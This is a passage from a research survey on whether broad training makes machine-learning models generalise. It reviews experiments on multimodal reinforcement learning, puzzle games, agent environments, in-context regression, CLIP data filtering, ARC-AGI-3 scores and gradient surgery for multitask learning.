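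Some skills carried over. For example, training on spatial tasks raised Qwen3-VL's science score by 6.6 points. But training on a single category usually left other skills unchanged or made them worse. With Qwen2.5-VL, training only on captions and instructions lowered the score in every other category by 2.1 to 7.7 points, and training only on any other category lowered the score for captions and instructions by 15.8 to 35.5 points. Training on the mixture improved both models in all six categories.

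So narrow training can make a model worse, and including roughly 17,000 examples from each category was enough to prevent this. But the mixture contained every category in the test, so the result doesn't show how broad training affects a category that is left out. Two other experiments in *Vero* each left one out, with different results. When Sarch and colleagues dropped recognition and knowledge from Qwen3-VL's training, its score in that category rose by 1.9 points, compared with 1.8 when they included it. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL on 500,000 examples from the five categories other than captions and instructions, its score for captions and instructions fell from 64.8 to 26.8.

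Much of that fall came from the form of the answers. Training on the five categories rewarded short answers that a program can check, and the model began to give short answers to everything. Guidance in the prompt and a stricter answer format brought the score back to 47.7 without any examples of captioning, recovering more than half of the loss. Only adding the missing category raised the score above its starting point, to 70.6. Performance on recognition questions probably didn't fall because they also have short answers, so training on the other categories didn't conflict with them.

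The amount of reasoning also varied widely with the training category. Qwen3-VL wrote an average of 1,983 words of reasoning on spatial tasks after training on them, and 76 on recognition and knowledge tasks after training on those. A model trained on one category therefore learns how much to reason as well as the subject matter, and it may keep reasoning at that length on tasks that need more or less.

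### Puzzles and games

Gym-V, a collection of 179 visual puzzles and games that a program can generate in any quantity, allows a stricter test. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model on one category of puzzle at a time, always keeping two of the category's puzzles for testing, so even the results within a category are for puzzles the model hadn't practised. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to or took from the untrained model's score.

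| Trained on | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

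Most of the numbers are positive, so skills carried over more often than they interfered. Geometry was the worst source of transfer. Meng and colleagues think this is because most geometry tasks only require reading a single quantity off a picture, whereas cognition tasks, which include rotating objects mentally and completing patterns, exercise several skills. They rank cognition first for transfer breadth, which they define as the sum of all the gains from a source.

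That sum includes the gain on cognition itself, which is the largest number in the table. If we exclude each source's gain in its own category, cognition drops to fifth of six. This second ranking isn't fair either, because cognition scores rose a lot after every kind of training, and only the other five sources get credit for that. Comparing sources on the same test is more reliable. Cognition was the best outside source for geometry and puzzles but the worst for logic. The table is much stronger evidence that geometry transfers badly than that cognition transfers best. It also can't show that narrowness held geometry back, because it has only one category of each kind.

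In half of the categories, training on some outside source helped more than training on the category itself. For example, logic training helped more with new algorithm tasks (2.3 points) than algorithm training did (0.9). A gap that small may be chance, but it suggests that category labels are a poor guide to which tasks share a skill. The gains on graphs may have been near zero because the models in the table couldn't read the pictures, in which case any reasoning skill they had learned couldn't have helped. In another experiment, a model made little progress at finding the longest path in a picture, but nearly mastered the task once it also had a written description.

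Games that take many moves gave more extreme results. In FrozenLake, the player must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Training on this game raised the model's score from 0.3 to 97.7, and training on any of three other games raised it to between 26 and 45. But training on FrozenLake lowered the score in 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles, by 2.7 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to default to careful, local moves, which suit FrozenLake but not 2048, where each move rearranges the whole board. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by looking at which moves the model chose, and this was the only loss among twelve pairings of different games. The large gains in FrozenLake are also hard to interpret, because a model that starts near zero may be failing at something as basic as stating a legal move, which practice at any game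 could fix.

### Two laboratories, two answers

Companies that build the largest models have reported results that seem to conflict. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used a program to generate 1,827 artificial environments for its model DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), each with its own data, tools and automatic checker. In one, the model has to plan a three-day trip without repeating a hotel or restaurant, within a budget that depends on the price of the second night. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. Reinforcement learning on these general tasks improved the model on three benchmarks of tool use, whereas reinforcement learning only on code and search did not. However, Xiaomi claims in its account of MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) that training a code agent, which edits files and runs commands to fix software, generalises widely.

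These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two companies' experiments weren't closely matched. DeepSeek's negative result comes from training on code and search together, and covers only three tests, all of tool use. Code training could improve a model's mathematics without changing those three scores, much as training in one of Guru's domains helped with some others but not the rest. The starting model also matters. One that already knows how to use unfamiliar tools might do so more reliably after practising on code, while one that doesn't would gain nothing. The finished products can't settle the question either, since both companies merge separately trained experts into one model.

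Both companies were describing their own products. DeepSeek's result is more informative because it compares two kinds of training within one laboratory. However, it is easy to explain without assuming that the model gained a general skill. The artificial environments gave the model practice with tools it hadn't used before, which is what the three benchmarks test, and coding and searching are less like the benchmarks.

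### More environments, or more of the same?

Agent-World (April 2026) increased the number of training environments from none to 1,978, and the average score over four benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Each addition contributed less than the one before. However, a larger set of environments usually also brings more tasks and more training, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

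He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate these. They vary three quantities: the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of times a model attempts the same task in the same environment. Their measure of failure is L = −ln(p), where p is the success rate and ln the natural logarithm. A success rate of 25% gives an L of 1.39, a rate of 50% gives 0.69, and perfect success gives zero. For each quantity D, they fit a power law:

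L = K·D^(−α) + L∞

L∞ is the failure that remains however large D becomes, and K sets the scale. Doubling D multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), so the term shrinks faster when α is larger. The main results come from mathematics problems that Qwen3, a later open model than Qwen2.5, solved using a Python tool. The first two columns of figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter version, and the last column assumes that the law holds well beyond the measured range.

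| What increases | Exponent | Cut in its term per doubling | Increase needed to halve its term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 7% | 545 times |

The amount of training can't explain the improvement in the environment experiment, because every run used 10,240 tasks, about two million attempts and 1,000 updates to the model. Going from 8 environments to 256 cut the visits to each environment from 32,000 to 1,000. The amount of data varied only in the experiment on repeated attempts, where more attempts meant more data. When He and colleagues corrected for that, the exponent for attempts fell further, to 0.07 or 0.08.

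Adding tasks helped when there were many environments, but made almost no difference when there were few. This is what one would expect if a model trained on few environments learns their quirks, because new tasks in the same environments share those quirks. The result matters in practice because writing another task for an existing environment usually takes much less work than building a new environment. In a final comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters, dividing the budget according to the fitted laws gave 51.3% success, against 42.9% when the same budget was spent mostly on repeated attempts.

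Some other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with the exponents. In a preliminary experiment with the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same kind of problem, 64, 128, 256 and 512 environments gave success rates of 28.1%, 30.4%, 31.2% and 31.5%. Those doublings reduced L by about 6%, 2% and 1%, but the slopes that He and colleagues report between 4 and 384 environments imply a reduction of at least 22% per doubling. They claim only the order of the exponents, not the exact values, and the order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, method and domain they tried. That caution seems right until somebody else repeats the experiment.

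### New worlds and new tools

In the mathematics experiment, the new environments differed fairly modestly from the old ones, because every environment was a version of the same Python tool. One version remembered variables between steps, another forgot them, and one cut off its output after 200 characters. The exponent of 0.41 therefore describes variety in how a tool behaves rather than in where an agent works.

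He and colleagues could separate the two for software, apps and websites. They call each software repository, app or website a world, and they made many versions of each world with different tools, feedback and checkers. They then kept the number of environments at 64 and varied the number of worlds, so a single repository had 64 versions, while eight repositories had eight versions each. The table gives success rates in per cent.

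| Worlds × versions of each | Software | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 28.5 |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 31.3 |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1 | 36.5 | – |

Adding more worlds helped at every step, with the amount of training held constant. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. He and colleagues also fitted a curve, which gave an exponent of 0.44 for new worlds and 0.28 for new versions of a world, about the same as for new tasks. In the mathematics setting, changing only the content, such as the starting state, gave an exponent of 0.07. So a developer who generates thousands of environments by shuffling the names and numbers in one of them gains very little variety. The 98,000 CoinRun levels had the same problem, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

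However, the range extends to only eight worlds, and by the last step the gain had already dropped below one point. The experiments on data used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The tests also weren't equally demanding. The software tests used 12 repositories, none of which appeared in the reinforcement learning. Each app test required at least one app that was new to the model, though others could be familiar. The website tests used new tasks on the same five sites used in training.

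### Could familiarity produce the same curves?

Agent-World's curve rises and then flattens, as in the coverage model described earlier, where the learner never gets better at unfamiliar tasks. A system slowly acquiring a general skill could produce the same curve, and we can't tell the two apart from an average over four benchmarks.

The mixtures in Guru and Vero can't show whether training carries over to new domains, since every domain in the main tests was also in the mixture. The website results have a similar problem. The test tasks came from five sites, and the models had trained on between one and four of them. Training on more of these sites should raise a model's score even if nothing it learns on one site carries over to another.

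The software results look more promising because no test repository was used in training, though a test repository can still resemble a training one. Suppose an agent fixes 26% of the problems in repositories that resemble at least one it trained on and 8% in all others, and that each training repository independently has a 56% chance of resembling any given test repository. With W training repositories, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.44^W, so the expected success rate is 8 + 18 × (1 − 0.44^W) per cent.

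| Training repositories | Coverage model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| 8 | 26.0% | 26.1% |

The three numbers in the coverage model were chosen to fit four measurements, and a curve for a growing general skill could fit them too, so the close fit is not evidence that coverage is the right explanation. It does show that scores on unseen repositories could rise even if the agent got no better at unfamiliar ones. The test repositories are also public, so Qwen3 may have trained on their code before the reinforcement learning began, in which case they were not strictly unseen. This can't explain why training on eight repositories worked better than training on one, because every run started from the same pretrained model.

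Researchers lack a measure of how much the test repositories differ from the training ones, which would let them look only at the least similar. Human labels such as "logic" and "algorithms" probably won't work as that measure, because in Gym-V, training on one of these categories sometimes helped with the other more than training on the other category itself.

He and colleagues come nearest to such a test with the versions of a world. They describe each version by four features, such as the kind of tool and the form of the feedback, which have 4, 4, 3 and 8 possible settings, giving 384 combinations. They built one set of 16 environments that includes every setting and another of 48 that includes every pair of settings. Success was 27.8% after training on the first set, 31.6% after the second and 34.5% after a set of 256, so adding environments still helped even after the training set included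 every setting or every pair.

The simplest version of the coverage view therefore fails, at least for tools. Its defenders can still argue that the larger set contains more triples of settings, and so closer matches to what the test requires. Answering them would require showing that an agent trained on 256 environments needs less practice with an unfamiliar tool than one trained on 16.

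## Does broad training reach beyond what it covered?

Small mathematical problems allow a stricter test than software repositories, because nobody can measure well how similar repositories are to one another. With mathematical problems, researchers choose every training task and can calculate how a system that had only memorised those tasks would answer new ones. A network that does better than this on new tasks must have done more than memorise.

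### Memorising tasks or learning to solve them

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. In a one-number version of their problem, as in the earlier multiplication example, a network has to work out a hidden multiplier w from pairs of numbers x and y, where y is w times x plus random noise. In the actual experiments, w and x were lists of eight numbers, and the network was a small transformer, the same type as GPT-2. The researchers drew M values of w at random from a bell curve centred on zero and took the training tasks from this fixed list.

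There are two ideal ways to solve the problem. A memoriser keeps the list w₁ to w_M. For each entry it computes Eᵢ, the total squared error that entry would make on the examples, and then averages the entries, giving more weight to those with small errors:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. No method has a smaller average error on tasks from the list. Ridge regression ignores the list and fits a line to the examples. With one number, its estimate is

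ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

The σ² in the denominator pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, because small multipliers are more common than large ones. This is the best method when w can take any value on the bell curve.

Suppose the training list contains only −1 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. The network gets two examples, with x = 1 and x = 2, and neither happens to contain noise.

| True multiplier | Memoriser's estimate | Ridge estimate |
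|---|---|---|
| 2 (on the list) | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 1 (not on the list) | 2.00 | 0.95 |

The memoriser is slightly better on the old task and badly wrong on the new one.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its answers moved closer to those of ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks. Every run used about 128 million sequences of examples, so the number of tasks caused the change.

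Raventós and colleagues added training sequences without adding tasks, and place the turning point between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that point, the extra sequences moved the network towards the memoriser and away from the best answers on new tasks, while above it they made the network better at new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether coverage could still explain the transformer's success on new tasks. One of the thousands of training tasks might always be close to the new one, and a network too small to store them all exactly might store blurred versions. They blurred the memoriser's stored tasks by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. They also lengthened the lists from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32. The number of training tasks needed to fill the space of possible tasks densely grows exponentially with the length of the lists, but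 the turning point only rose from about 16,000 to about 65,000.

The training didn't directly reward being good at new tasks. Memorising the training tasks gives smaller errors on them, so the network became good at new tasks only by falling short of the best possible training score. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours the more general solution, but they don't identify it. A smaller transformer switched from memorising to the more general solution somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so a network that can memorise more may need more tasks before it switches.

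### From numbers to pictures

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar change with pictures. The researchers made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They scrambled the pixels with a different random transformation for each task and shuffled which label went with which digit. A transformer received a series of labelled pictures from one task and had to label the next picture.

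When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was facing, which didn't help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned from the examples on new tasks too. An ordinary classifier, which sees one picture at a time, never succeeded on new tasks, even when a larger version could fit more of the training tasks. This supports the advocates of meta-learning, because the variety of tasks produced a general method only in a network that could practise learning from examples.

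After training the transformer only on scrambled digits, Kirsch and colleagues tested it on other collections of pictures. The table compares its accuracy on the hundredth picture, after 99 labelled ones, with that of a network that learns each task from scratch by ordinary gradient descent. Guessing would score 10%.

| Test pictures | Transformer trained on scrambled digits | Gradient descent from scratch |
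|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photos) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The results on clothes and characters are impressive because nothing in the training data resembled them. Both methods did badly on the photos and house numbers, perhaps because 99 examples were too few.

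### Tasks outside the trained region

In the regression experiment, the new tasks came from the same bell curve as the old ones. Baxter's theorem also assumes that old and new tasks come from the same distribution. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They represented tasks as points on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere and trained each transformer only on tasks in a cap around a fixed point, within a set angle of it. They then tested each transformer on tasks from the whole sphere, including some almost directly opposite that point.

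When the cap extended less than about 120° from its centre, the transformers did well inside it and worse outside. With wider caps, they did equally well everywhere. With noisy examples, the threshold rose to about 135°. Making the network deeper or changing the number of dimensions didn't move the 120° threshold.

Even a network that had memorised every task in the cap could not do equally well outside it, because the best it could do there would be to pick the nearest task inside. But a 120° cap covers 75% of an ordinary sphere's surface and about 94% of a ten-dimensional one, so the networks did equally well everywhere only after training had covered most of the possible tasks. The partial successes may be better evidence of generalisation. With a 45° cap, which covers under 1% of the ten-dimensional surface, transformers already did better on nearly opposite tasks than picking the nearest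 trained task would.

Goddard and colleagues also varied both the number of tasks and the width of the cap, in 480 networks. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could do new tasks only inside that cap. The networks did well everywhere only when they were trained on many tasks spread over a wide cap. Similarly, CoinRun's 100,000 levels were a large but narrow set, because the coin was in the same place in all of them, whereas a set in which the coin moved is wider.

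*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar switch in networks that predict random sequences. Networks trained on few processes memorised them, while those trained on enough went straight to a general method. But Goddard and colleagues list earlier experiments in which transformers did badly when the inputs changed rather than the task, or when the relationship between inputs and outputs was of a different kind. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on some mathematical functions and tested it on others. The model behaved as if it were fitting the kind of function it had been trained on to the new examples.

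Broad training can therefore change the method a network learns as well as the cases it stores. But in each successful experiment, a single method solved every task. The line tasks always involved fitting a line to points, and the picture tasks always had ten labels and a series of solved examples. Wang and colleagues' result suggests what happens when a new task needs a different method.

### Removing look-alikes from CLIP's training

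Researchers can't list every task in natural data, but they can remove some of the training examples and see which abilities the model loses. This can help settle a question Fang and colleagues left open, which is whether CLIP had learned to handle styles it hadn't seen or had already trained on the styles in the tests. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures for training such models, contains many drawings.

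Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first used another CLIP model to measure how closely test pictures resembled training ones. CLIP did clearly better on pictures that were more similar. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, CLIP identified up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data, but 35% of those least like anything in it.

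The researchers then took about 200 million of the web pictures, added ImageNet's training photos, and removed every picture that was more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet photo was. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left none that were, by this measure, closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's photos. CLIP retrained on the remaining pictures scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photos would score about 14%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, a similar removal lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

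This evidence that CLIP's abilities reach beyond what its training covered is weaker than it looks, because CLIP could still learn what sketches look like. To test whether it could recognise a sketch of a dog, the researchers removed close matches to that sketch from the training data but kept sketches of other animals.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed the gap by removing the whole style. They sorted 19,000 random web pictures into natural photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. They found that the filtered collection from 2023 contained at least 11 million renditions. They then built a new training set of 57 million natural photographs and compared it with other sets of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, which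 had mixed the two styles.

| Training set (57 million pictures) | Accuracy on natural photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Filtering renditions out of the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The filtered model was no worse than an unfiltered one on natural photographs, so the filtering hadn't damaged it in general. More data didn't close the gap. On most sets of renditions, the filtered model was about 0.4 times as accurate as the unfiltered one, whether they had trained on 4 million pictures or 57 million.

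The two experiments are consistent if a style counts as covered once the training data contain enough examples of it, even of other objects. Removing close matches to the test pictures reduces performance only slightly because other sketches remain, whereas removing the whole style reduces it a lot. This supports a looser version of the coverage view, one that doesn't require a near copy of each test picture.

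The remaining 17.8% is far above chance, since the tests have hundreds of possible labels. Some of it may come from imperfect filtering. The classifier that picked the natural photographs was right 98% of the time on one sample and 95% on another, so one to three million of the 57 million pictures may have been ambiguous or renditions. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model trained on more natural photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A model that relied only on coverage would need the same number of renditions however many photographs it had seen. The model had therefore learned something useful about drawings from the natural photographs, although the experiment varied their number rather than their variety.

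### Familiar parts in new combinations

A model might be able to handle a new combination if it has seen the parts separately. For example, CLIP could learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this with purpose-built training sets. Training on more styles helped CLIP with unfamiliar styles and with new combinations of style and object. But seeing some objects in a style didn't reliably help it recognise others in the same style, and sometimes it did worse than on a style it had never seen. The 2023 result therefore can't depend on a general ability to combine any style with any object.

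Objects in the same picture are another kind of combination. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used artificial pictures of object pairs and measured how much more often each pair appeared together in LAION-400M than chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, with a gap of 18% between rare and common pairs. CLIP had seen every object separately, but that didn't make all combinations equally easy. Larger models improved only a little.

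*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports a slightly more encouraging result. It tested CLIP on real photographs of objects that never occurred together in pretraining, and found that CLIP tended to do better the more often each object had appeared without the others. Frequent exposure to the separate objects can thus partly make up for never having seen them together.

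### How often a concept appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted the training examples of each concept instead of removing them. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test sets and searched five training collections for examples where the concept appeared in both the picture and its caption. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten models that match pictures with text and 24 that generate pictures.

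Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures of a concept, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. The pattern held when the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests were removed. It also held in models trained entirely on 30 million artificial pictures, which had a different mix of concepts.

The "Let It Wag!" test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was smaller for more capable models, which suggests that later models may depend less on how often a concept appears in the training data.

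Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. Telling two similar birds apart is harder than recognising a T-shirt, however many pictures of each the model has seen. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between how often an ImageNet class appears in training and how well CLIP recognises it, and good accuracy on some rare classes. This need not contradict Udandarao and colleagues, whose curves average many concepts of similar frequency. Averaging removes the scatter among individual concepts, so frequency can predict average accuracy well even if it is a poor predictor of accuracy on any single concept.

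Neither result directly tests what happens when a concept is missing from training. A rising curve shows that models learn slowly from the pictures they get, but it doesn't rule out that they also learn from pictures of other things. The slow learning supports Sutskever's complaint that models need far more examples than people do.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Language models train on so much text that researchers can rarely remove a topic from it, but they can alter a familiar task instead. In base 10, 25 + 37 is 62, but in base 9 it is 63, because a 1 carried to the next column stands for nine. A model that has learned how addition works in general should do well in both bases, while one that has mainly learned base-10 sums should do much worse in base 9.

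*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this idea to 11 tasks with GPT-4 and other leading models of the time. The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, even when a separate check showed that they had understood the change, but in most cases they still did better than chance. These models are long out of date, but the design is useful because both versions of each task require the same underlying skill.

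*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) ran a similar test on models trained with reinforcement learning. The models had to solve problems using a stated rule that contradicted what they had learned. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on the ordinary test and 41.2% on this one, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. In their written reasoning, models went back to the familiar fact. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how those would do.

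The drops also don't prove that a model lacks the general skill. A person who has driven on the right for thirty years will make mistakes on the left, but we wouldn't conclude that they have only memorized a routine. Changing a rule makes the task less familiar, but it also makes the right answer conflict with a strong habit. A model could fail because it can't reason from the new rule, or because the habit overrides that reasoning. A task with no familiar version would avoid this problem.

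### Games designed to be new

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, tried to build such tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games in which the player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. The games assume only very basic knowledge. Scores depend on how efficiently a system acts compared with people, so a system that wins after hundreds of wasted moves scores lower. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version with six games of eight to ten levels each, where every level introduced something new.

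People can solve all of the released environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for a later Anthropic model in *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its Standard harness, which it uses to compare models. A harness is the software that passes the game state to a model and carries out its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input.

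These scores come from games that the foundation doesn't publish, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Given these scores, the 0.50% doesn't prove that this kind of model is unable to learn an unfamiliar game.

But the rise in scores doesn't show why the later models succeeded. Developers had seen the public games and could have generated thousands of similar ones for reinforcement learning. The foundation warns in its own paper that training data aimed at earlier ARC-AGI tests had made overfitting possible. Models trained on such games would do better on the private games too, just as agents trained on many CoinRun levels do well on new ones. Alternatively, the companies might have trained on a wider range of other environments, and the ability to learn new games might have followed, as Amodei expects. The scores would look the same in either case, and neither company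 has published enough about its training data to show which explanation is right.

The scoring covers only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It compares how many moves a system and a person need within a game, but it doesn't count how many similar games the system practised beforehand.

Astra had the same training in both tests, so a lack of relevant training can't explain the 37-point gap between the two harnesses. Many of its losses on the Standard harness probably came from trouble keeping track of what it had learned during a long game. A low score on a new task therefore doesn't always mean that the training failed to cover it, and the 0.50% from March may understate what those models could have done with better software.

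A developer could largely answer this question by training two versions of a model, one with games in its training data and one without, and testing both on ARC-AGI-3. If the version without games did nearly as well, its broad training would have generalised to tasks it hadn't covered.

### What each side has to explain

Anyone who thinks broad training helps only by covering nearby tasks has to explain the regression results. The transformers beat a memoriser with the best possible blur and eventually handled tasks on the far side of the sphere, so having a similar task in training isn't enough to explain their success. The best reply is that such problems have one solution method, which the training did cover, whereas ordinary work needs many. That is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that breadth can produce a general method where one exists. The coverage view also has to account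 for why photographs reduced the number of drawings CLIP needed.

When CLIP was trained on 57 million varied photographs, it had less than half its usual accuracy on drawings, and the shortfall was about the same with 4 million. Advocates of broad training could reply that the photographs were all in one style and so lacked the variety that mattered, but that reply can excuse any failure unless they say before the test which kind of variety matters. They also have to explain why some of the most broadly trained models scored 0.50% on games that people can solve, since the harness accounts for only part of the low score.

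The later rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't yet support either side over the other, because both can explain it. The evidence that would decide between them is in the companies' training records.

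## What breadth costs, and when specialists do better

Training a model on more tasks can make it worse at the ones it already does. Training on FrozenLake lowered a model's score on the game 2048, and Aribandi and colleagues found that many pairs of language tasks lowered each other's scores. A single model trained for everything may therefore perform somewhat worse on each task, and several teams have measured this loss and tried to recover it.

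### Tasks that pull in different directions

Suppose two tasks share a network with two parameters. Task A improves fastest if the parameters change by (1, 0), meaning the first increases by 1 and the second doesn't change. Task B improves fastest if they change by (−2, 1). These vectors are the tasks' gradients, with signs chosen to point towards improvement. Ordinary multitask training adds them and takes the step (−1, 1).

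We can estimate a step's effect on a task by multiplying the step by the task's gradient, component by component, and adding the results. For task A this gives (−1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = −1, so task A gets worse. For task B it gives (−1 × −2) + (1 × 1) = 3, so task B improves. The step favours task B because task B has the larger gradient.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the same calculation, applied to the pair, gives a negative number. Here it gives −2. Their method, PCGrad, then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

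g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

The squared length of task B's gradient is 5, so task A's gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4). The same operation turns task B's gradient into (0, 1), and the new step is the sum of the two adjusted gradients.

| Step | Effect on task A | Effect on task B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum: (−1, 1) | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| PCGrad: (0.2, 1.4) | +0.2 | +1 | +1.2 |

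PCGrad helps both tasks, but the plain sum does more for the two combined, even though the steps happen to be equally long. So conflict alone isn't a reason to alter the gradients, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They argue, however, that these estimates hold only for very small steps. If the loss curves sharply, the plain step might improve task B by 1 instead of the predicted 3 and worsen task A by 2 instead of the predicted 1, making the total worse. For two tasks, they prove that one PCGrad step beats one ordinary step if the gradients conflict strongly enough and differ enough in size, and if the loss curves sharply enough for the step size.

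PCGrad can also get stuck, because when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, removing the conflict leaves no update. In the one-parameter example used to explain MAML, where the tasks' best values were 0 and 1, PCGrad would stop at any value between them, while joint training would continue to the best compromise, 0.75. Yu and colleagues think this is unlikely in real networks because gradients vary randomly from one batch of examples to the next.

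### How good was the plain sum?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including more than 30 percentage points on some reinforcement-learning problems. Other teams proposed rival methods, usually with evidence that these also beat simply summing the task losses.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, suspected that these comparisons had underestimated the plain sum. They trained it with the usual single-task techniques, such as stopping early or penalising large weights, and compared it with PCGrad and several other methods on image tasks and in reinforcement learning. None consistently beat it. They also point out that several earlier papers had reported scores on the validation data, which researchers use to choose between models, instead of on a separate test set.

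The plain sum also needs much less memory and computation, because it uses only one combined gradient. Most of the special methods need a gradient for each task, so their extra memory and computation grow with the number of tasks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods had worked mainly by preventing the network from fitting its training data too closely, which the standard aids do more simply. They cite a review by Xin and colleagues, also from 2022, that reached a similar conclusion after matching the special methods just by adjusting each task's weight.

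These results undermine the claim that multitask training needs special treatment of gradients, but they don't show that a generalist performs as well as specialists, because both teams compared ways of training a generalist. Training on a plain sum of the task losses could match every rival method and still do worse than training a separate network for each task. Kurin and colleagues note that published studies disagree about whether it does.

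### Gradient surgery returns

The question arose again when developers began using reinforcement learning to train language models in several domains at once. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where a program checks the answer, and on open-ended chat, where another model scores the reply.

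Training on the two domains in turn worked badly. With Qwen, a model trained on mathematics first scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained only on chat. Cai and colleagues think this is because training on mathematics makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves it less to explore when chat training begins. When every batch mixed the two domains, the model did worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics, even when 90% of the examples were mathematics.

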